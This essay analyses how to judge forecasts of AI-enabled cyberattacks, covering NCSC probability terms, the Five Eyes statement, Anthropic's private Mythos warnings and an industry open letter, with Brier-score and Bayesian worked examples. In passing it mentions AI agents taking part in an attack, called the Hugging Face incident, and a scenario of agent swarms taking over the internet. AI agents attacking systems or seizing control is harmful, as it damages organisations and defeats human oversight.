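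The count of nationally significant incidents is also hard to interpret. In an April 2026 Reuters report, Richard Horne said the NCSC was still handling about four a week (Daily Maverick, 2026). At that pace, it would have handled about 130 between September 2025 and the day of the report, but the NCSC later counted only 80 for the full year. Horne may have been using the previous year's average, which was also about four a week, or the NCSC may have reclassified some incidents. A forecast based on this count would need a fixed definition of a nationally significant incident.

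The NCSC uses the strongest term on the scale, "almost certain", more than any other. It applied the term to nine of the 14 likelihoods in its key judgements of January 2024 and May 2025. Several of those nine judgements are close to true by definition, such as the one that insufficient security will give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. They may still be useful to a board that hasn't thought about the subject, but they can't be used to judge how well the analysts forecast.

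### Making a judgement checkable and scoring it

The 2028 ransomware judgement could become a proper forecast with more precise wording:

> There is an 85 percent chance that at least one operator of UK critical national infrastructure will suffer a ransomware attack between 4 November 2026 and 31 December 2028 using malware that queries an AI model while it runs. The event counts if an independent panel with access to the NCSC's incident files confirms it by 30 June 2029.

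This version fixes the dates and allows time for an investigation. It also defines "AI-powered malware" as malware that consults a model while running. If malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help counted, the event might already have happened without anyone being able to prove it. Malware that consults a model while running leaves better evidence but is probably rarer, so the NCSC might give this version a probability below 85 percent. The panel lets outsiders learn the result without seeing secret files, and keeps the NCSC from judging its own forecast.

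The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The NCA's forecast about ransomware is definite enough to score. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent, so the midpoint, 30 percent, can serve as the probability that another crime would replace ransomware in 2024. None did, and at the end of that year the NCSC still considered ransomware the most pervasive cyber threat to UK organisations. The score is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09, or between 0.06 and 0.12 across the whole range. The stronger phrase "highly unlikely", at 15 percent, would have scored better, at 0.02.

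That doesn't prove the NCA was too cautious. An event with a 30 percent chance fails to happen 70 percent of the time, so one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. To judge the NCSC's use of "highly likely", someone would need perhaps 20 checkable judgements with that label. If the forecaster's true rate was 85 percent, about 17 should come true, but there would still be about a 7 percent chance that 14 or fewer did. Three assessments with a few checkable judgements each provide far too few.

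The best reason to score these judgements anyway is that analysts who expect a score have to decide what would count as being wrong before they choose their words. This takes time, and some important judgements can't be made that precise without losing their point. The NCSC could reasonably keep its broad judgements for general readers and add two or three checkable forecasts to each assessment.

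### "Months, not years"

Agencies also issue warnings without using the scale. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint statement to business and government leaders. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" and that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence.

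The timeline in that passage is for a change in what models can do. The agencies also wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Neither statement gives a date or a probability for an attack.

Many readers got a different message from the coverage:

| Version | What is months away |
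|---|---|
| The agencies' statement | A transformation of attack and defence capabilities, and outdated assumptions about risk |
| CyberScoop | Advanced hacking capabilities that are broadly available to the public |
| Computer Weekly's headline | AI-powered attacks, which "may be" months away |
| The Decoder, citing the Guardian | Models able to take down governments and businesses |
| Gizmodo | AI-driven catastrophes, described as imminent |

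Computer Weekly's headline is wrong if taken literally, because the espionage group that Anthropic caught had already used AI in its break-ins in 2025. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* at least presents the risk as a capability, while Gizmodo turned the risk into a forecast of disaster.

CyberScoop's interpretation is the most useful because it can be checked. Its reporter took the agencies to mean that capabilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 would be widely available within the year, even though developers were restricting access. This forecast came true in about five months, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, a model that AISI found comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

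CyberScoop also noted that the agencies cited no secret sources. They may have had some, but public test results were enough to support what they wrote. Assumptions can become outdated in months. AISI, for example, had to replace its first estimate of the doubling time after three months.

### The post of December 2026

Six months later, a single test led to official advice. The NCSC's Peter Haigh responded to AISI's Zero Energy results on 1 December, the day they were published, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to its subtitle, progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

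A week earlier, the NCSC had written that the AI tools in the autumn attacks gave a typical attacker no new capability, as Martin reported. The two posts are consistent, because the earlier one was about tools attackers were already using and the December one was about models they couldn't yet use freely. It makes sense to give the advice early, because many organisations will need the time to fix old systems before open models catch up.

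The headline about a "major step change" gives no probability, so readers can't use it to update the November judgement on ransomware or the older one on fully automated attacks. The most informative follow-up would be to publish both judgements again with the analysts' current probability terms, even if those haven't changed.

Good advice doesn't always need a precise probability. Suppose faster patching would cost a company £20,000 a year, and a successful attack would cost it £1 million. Patching faster pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 2 percentage points, so the company should do it whether the reduction is 5 points or 15. An insurer would charge the company very different premiums in those two cases, and the December headline wouldn't help it choose between them.

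## How private warnings are formed and how to weigh them

The NCSC publishes its judgements, so outsiders can compare them with later events. But governments often hear about a new model earlier, in a private briefing from the company that built it, and the public learns of the briefing only if someone tells a journalist. Anthropic's warning about Mythos became known this way in March 2026.

### The Mythos warning, date by date

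The first disclosure came when a draft blog post about Mythos leaked because of human error and a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public learned about the likelihood of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Anthropic's draft post leaks | Coming models will outpace defenders |
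| 29 March | Axios reports the private warnings | Large-scale attacks are "much more likely in 2026" |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits access to it | Attacks "could" become much more frequent and destructive |
| 7–14 April | Anthropic confirms that it briefed officials | Nothing new |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, an equally powerful model with safeguards | Nothing new |

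Anthropic's own published statements are weaker than the reported warning. In the leaked draft, the company called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 7 April announcement, says that without safeguards such capabilities "could make cyberattacks of all kinds much more frequent and destructive". That sentence describes a possibility, covers attacks of every size and gives no date.

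The claim about large-scale attacks in 2026 comes only from Axios, which paraphrased it. The column credits "top AI and government officials" for its general account but doesn't attribute this claim to anyone. The claim might be close to what Anthropic told officials, or an official's summary. The unnamed source who had attended a briefing on the coming models thought only that a large attack "could" happen that year. The columnists added the most vivid language, such as "a hacker's dream weapon" and a comparison with an infinite warehouse of criminals who never sleep.

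Anthropic later confirmed the briefings but not the claim. Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) cited an unnamed company official, who said that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials, including at CISA and CAISI, on the model's offensive and defensive uses before any outside release. The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) reported the same confirmation. Alper's *Anthropic talking to the Trump administration about its next AI model* (2026) reported that co-founder Jack Clark said publicly on 13 April that "we're talking to them about Mythos". None of these statements included the words "much more likely" or "2026". The US officials may have heard a baseline, a probability and a definition of "large-scale", but nobody has published any of these.

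The wording also changed as other journalists repeated it. On 10 April, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) summarised the Axios report as a warning that the model "significantly increased the risk of cyberattacks". This summary, published within two weeks of the Axios report, left out the size of the attacks and the year.

### Why a developer warns in private

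Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos in March, so it couldn't publish the evidence without revealing the product. It also couldn't safely describe most of the flaws the model had found. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026) reported in April that 99 percent of them were still unpatched. A public description would have helped attackers more than it would have helped readers judge the warning.

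Anthropic partly solved this by publishing cryptographic hashes of the details. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text. Nobody can work back from the string to the text, but anyone who later receives the text can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match. Once a flaw has a fix, Anthropic can reveal the details and prove that it had them in April. Until then, readers can't tell from the hashes whether the flaws are serious.

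A private briefing can also start defensive work before attackers know there is anything to look for. The official who spoke to Nextgov said telling the government early about the model's abilities and risks had been "a priority from the start". According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the Energy and Treasury departments are responsible for safeguarding the power grid and the financial system, and the model could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable.

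But Anthropic also needed friends in government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from military contracts. One administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and told Axios that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". Anthropic could have been seeking allies this way even if everything it told officials was accurate.

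### What officials can ask for

Officials who receive a briefing can ask questions that newspaper readers can't, first of all about the raw results. Anthropic said publicly that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. To judge what that means for attacks, an official would need to know how many of them outside experts had confirmed, how often the model had failed, and what an attacker could do with each flaw. Two of the company's own examples differ a lot on the last point. A 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A chain of flaws in Linux gave complete control, but only to someone who already had an account on the machine. Neither would be enough on its own for a worm like WannaCry.

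Officials should also ask what attackers could already do without the new model. The security company AISLE found that small, freely available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. Nolan notes that AISLE gave the models the pieces of code that contained the flaws, whereas Mythos had to search through whole programs. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told her that this search is the hard part. If AISLE's result carried over to whole programs, Mythos would have added less risk than the warning suggested, but the risk before Mythos would have been higher than most people thought.

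The warning also depends on which attackers the company has in mind. Anthropic withheld Mythos, so criminals could use it in 2026 only if they stole it or misused a partner's access. If the warning was not about theft or misuse, it must have been about similar models from other developers, and its date depends on when those would arrive. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models were about six months from matching the best models at finding bugs. A security executive whom Nolan quotes said that Anthropic's own staff expected the capability to be broadly available in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. For large attacks to become much more likely in 2026, attackers would have needed the capability near the early end of that range. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived about that early, but attackers then had only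 a few months of the year left to use them.

The most useful request is for independent access. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview before the public could use it. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*, a law firm's account, notes that AISI could compare the model on the same basis with earlier ones it had tested. Anthropic told Platformer that it had offered to help the US government evaluate Mythos, but in early April it was unclear whether officials had accepted. British officials still thought outside access was too limited in December, when Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reported that Britain's spy chief had urged developers to open their labs to testing.

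### Reasons to discount a company's warning

A warning that a product is dangerous also advertises it as powerful. *Anthropic's Mythos Warning Was Both Responsible* (Low, 2026) reprints a Guardian column arguing that withholding a product makes people want it more. Investors were also paying attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that by spring, Anthropic was considering offers that valued it at more than $900 billion and aiming for a stock-market listing as early as October.

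The company also chooses what to disclose. It can describe the most impressive exploits and leave out the failures, and few outsiders can tell. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* quotes a complaint about safety testing in general that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that one demonstration had a protective barrier called a sandbox switched off, which made the attack much easier than a real one.

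Finally, false alarms do little harm to the people who raise them. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said that security companies and corporate security chiefs who pass on such warnings have a rational incentive to stress the worst consequences, even if they privately expect only a fraction of them.

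### Reasons to credit it

In March 2026, hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its chosen partners could study Mythos. If the model was dangerous, the company would be among the first to know, and a government that ignored everyone with a stake in it would have had few others to ask.

Anthropic also gave up revenue by withholding Mythos, and 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) puts the loss in the billions. A company that only wanted attention could have issued the same warning and sold the model anyway. But the loss may have been smaller, because Anthropic may not have been able to sell Mythos to everyone in the spring. According to The Next Web, the White House said the company lacked the computing power to expand access. An equally powerful model went on general release after two months.

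A company that frightens officials risks having its product regulated. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department over restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which officials said they would lift once the government's security concerns had been addressed. This happened weeks after the company filed for its stock-market listing, when its executives would have wanted to avoid such trouble.

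Later tests supported the claim about capability. Mythos Preview did well in AISI's April tests, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reported that a newer version completed every attack simulation the institute then had. These results make it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing, but they don't confirm that large attacks had become much more likely, because the simulated networks had no defenders.

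Swire and Ciaran Martin both took positions between alarm and dismissal. Swire called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said that many of his colleagues considered the model more of the same. He still advised every defender to take it seriously, but expected much less harm than in the worst cases. Martin thought it was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world, and compared AISI's test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Their view fits the evidence of 2026 well, since attacks increased in the autumn, but mostly through familiar weaknesses and with models less capable than Mythos.

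### How far a warning should move a belief

Bayes' rule can turn these reasons for trust and doubt into a number. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the risk of a large attack has sharply risen. The company would issue a warning 80 percent of the time if the risk had risen, and 40 percent of the time if it had not. After a warning, the official's belief should be

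0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46 percent

The warning is twice as likely if the risk has sharply risen as if it has not, so it doubles the odds of a sharp rise from 3:7 to 6:7. That is a substantial increase, but the official should still think a sharp rise slightly less likely than not.

The 40 percent covers every reason a company might give a false warning, including salesmanship and honest error. If the official thought the company would warn 70 percent of the time even without a sharp rise, the belief in a sharp rise would be only 33 percent. If giving a false warning would hurt the company enough to bring the 70 percent down to 10, the belief would be 77 percent. Commercial motives therefore matter only because they make a false warning more likely.

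Suppose that a finance ministry warns the banks after a briefing from the same company. If its officials had reached their view independently and were as reliable as the company, the odds would double again and the belief would rise from 46 to 63 percent. But if they would pass on the company's message 90 percent of the time whether or not it was right, their warning adds nothing. If they use some judgement, passing on 90 percent of correct messages and 80 percent of mistaken ones, the belief rises only to 49 percent.

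An independent test is more informative because it could contradict the company. Suppose a model would do well on such a test 90 percent of the time if the risk had sharply risen and 30 percent of the time if it had not. The 30 percent covers cases where the model is capable but attackers can't get it, or it doesn't supply what they lack. If the model did well after the company's warning, the estimated probability that the risk had sharply risen would increase to 72 percent. If it did poorly, the estimate would fall to 11 percent.

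The last column of the table shows what each belief implies for a $10 billion attack. The figures are based on the assumption that a sharp rise means the rate triples, which would raise the yearly chance from the historical 4 percent to 11 percent.

| Evidence | Belief that the risk has sharply risen | Yearly chance of a $10 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6.1% |
| Company's warning | 46% | 7.2% |
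| Company's warning, then a warning from officials it briefed | 49% | 7.4% |
| Company's warning, then a good result in an independent test | 72% | 9.0% |
| Company's warning, then a poor result in an independent test | 11% | 4.8% |

With these numbers, the company's warning raises the chance of an attack by about 1 percentage point. An official who heard "much more likely" and imagined a chance closer to 50% would have overreacted, even if the company was sincere.

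Warnings were at risk of being double counted in April 2026. Stephenson Harwood writes that within days of Anthropic's announcement, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned the heads of major banks, while the Bank of England and the NCSC began urgent discussions in Britain. Technology companies with early access also raised the alarm. A bank director who treated four such warnings as independent, each doubling the odds, would have raised their probability estimate from 30 to 87 percent, even though much of the evidence came from one company.

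Officials can sometimes add their own evidence, such as secret intelligence about a hostile state's plans. Companies with early access could add their own test results, but Cisco's statement that AI had "crossed a threshold" accompanied Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic is unlikely to have included a partner that was unimpressed. It helps to ask anyone repeating a warning what evidence they have beyond what the company showed them.

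### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August, five months after the private warnings, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others gave a similar warning in an open letter about a "limited window" for defence, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, says that "in the coming months" AI-enabled attacks "will become far more widespread and sophisticated".

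The signatories made this forecast publicly in their own words, so there is no doubt about who claimed what. It is also bolder than Anthropic's April announcement, because it uses "will" instead of "could". But it has no numbers either, and "the coming months" has no end date. The forecast is about how common and advanced attacks will become, so it could be right even if no single attack is large-scale.

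The letter's more than 100 signatures are not independent warnings, because the signatories agreed to one text and many stood to gain from its advice. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to put "cyber-capable AI in the hands of defenders", and several of them sell such AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) noted that they made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. They therefore gave up little by signing, whereas Anthropic had delayed a product in April. The timing also helped OpenAI draw attention away from the Hugging Face incident, an attack in which about 700 of its agents took part, according to an independent assessment. TechInformed reported that the letter came a day after the company published its full report on the incident.

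AI-assisted attacks became more common in the autumn, as the forecast said they would. The prediction that they would be "far more sophisticated" looks wrong so far, since the NCSC found no new techniques in them. The signatories also had some evidence beforehand. According to Axios, a wave of attacks on infrastructure was already under way in August, including one on US water systems that apparently used an AI-written script.

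By mid-September, Ciaran Martin had suggested also judging a warning by whether it explains how the harm would happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an essay that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Martin calls this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break in, stay on the machines or escape the police. The open letter does better by this standard because it names old bugs, unpatched software and weak logins as the openings attackers would use. The March warning, as reported, describes a model that can break into company and government systems but not who would have it.

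### Whether the events of 2026 can score the March warning

With less than four weeks of the year left, whether a large-scale AI-enabled cyberattack has occurred depends on what "large-scale" means, which was left undefined. At least one attack, the breach of an online software provider, qualifies if the term means reaching many organisations, but no known attack qualifies if it means causing $10 billion in damage. Neither fact is enough to determine whether such attacks had become more likely.

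Even a full year of data would barely help with the $10 billion cut-off. If an official thought, after the warning and a good test result, that there was a 72 percent chance the rate had tripled, a year without such an attack should lower that only to 70 percent, because a quiet year was likely either way. A lower cut-off is more informative. Attacks costing at least $1 billion have a historical chance of about 25 percent a year, and a year without one would lower the same belief from 72 to 59 percent.

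If officials and software makers acted on what Anthropic told them and prevented an attack, the year without one would make the company's warning look wrong. A careful forecaster would therefore state what response the forecast assumes, for example that software makers keep fixing flaws at the current pace.

More precise wording would have solved most of the other problems. The figures in the last column are invented.

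| Reported wording | What it leaves open | Wording that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Large-scale cyberattacks" | How large | At least one attack or linked campaign causing $1 billion or more in damage |
| "Much more likely" | How likely, and compared with what | A 45 percent chance, compared with 20 percent if no model this capable existed |
| "In 2026" | Whether attacks before the warning count | Between 1 April and 31 December 2026 |
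| "Mythos" makes them more likely | Whether the attackers must use Mythos | Attacks by anyone, with any tools |

Only the 45 percent estimate could be checked against actual events. The 20 percent estimate is for a world without such models, which nobody can observe, but officials could have asked independent forecasters to estimate the same probability to see whether Anthropic's figure was unusual.

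Anthropic could still have kept the forecast from the public in March. It could have published only a hash, as it did for the unpatched flaws, and revealed the text in January 2027. The text would need to include some random characters, because otherwise anyone could discover the forecast by hashing the text with every percentage from 0 to 100 until one matched. The officials would also need to keep a copy, so that the company couldn't publish hashes of several forecasts and reveal only the most accurate one.
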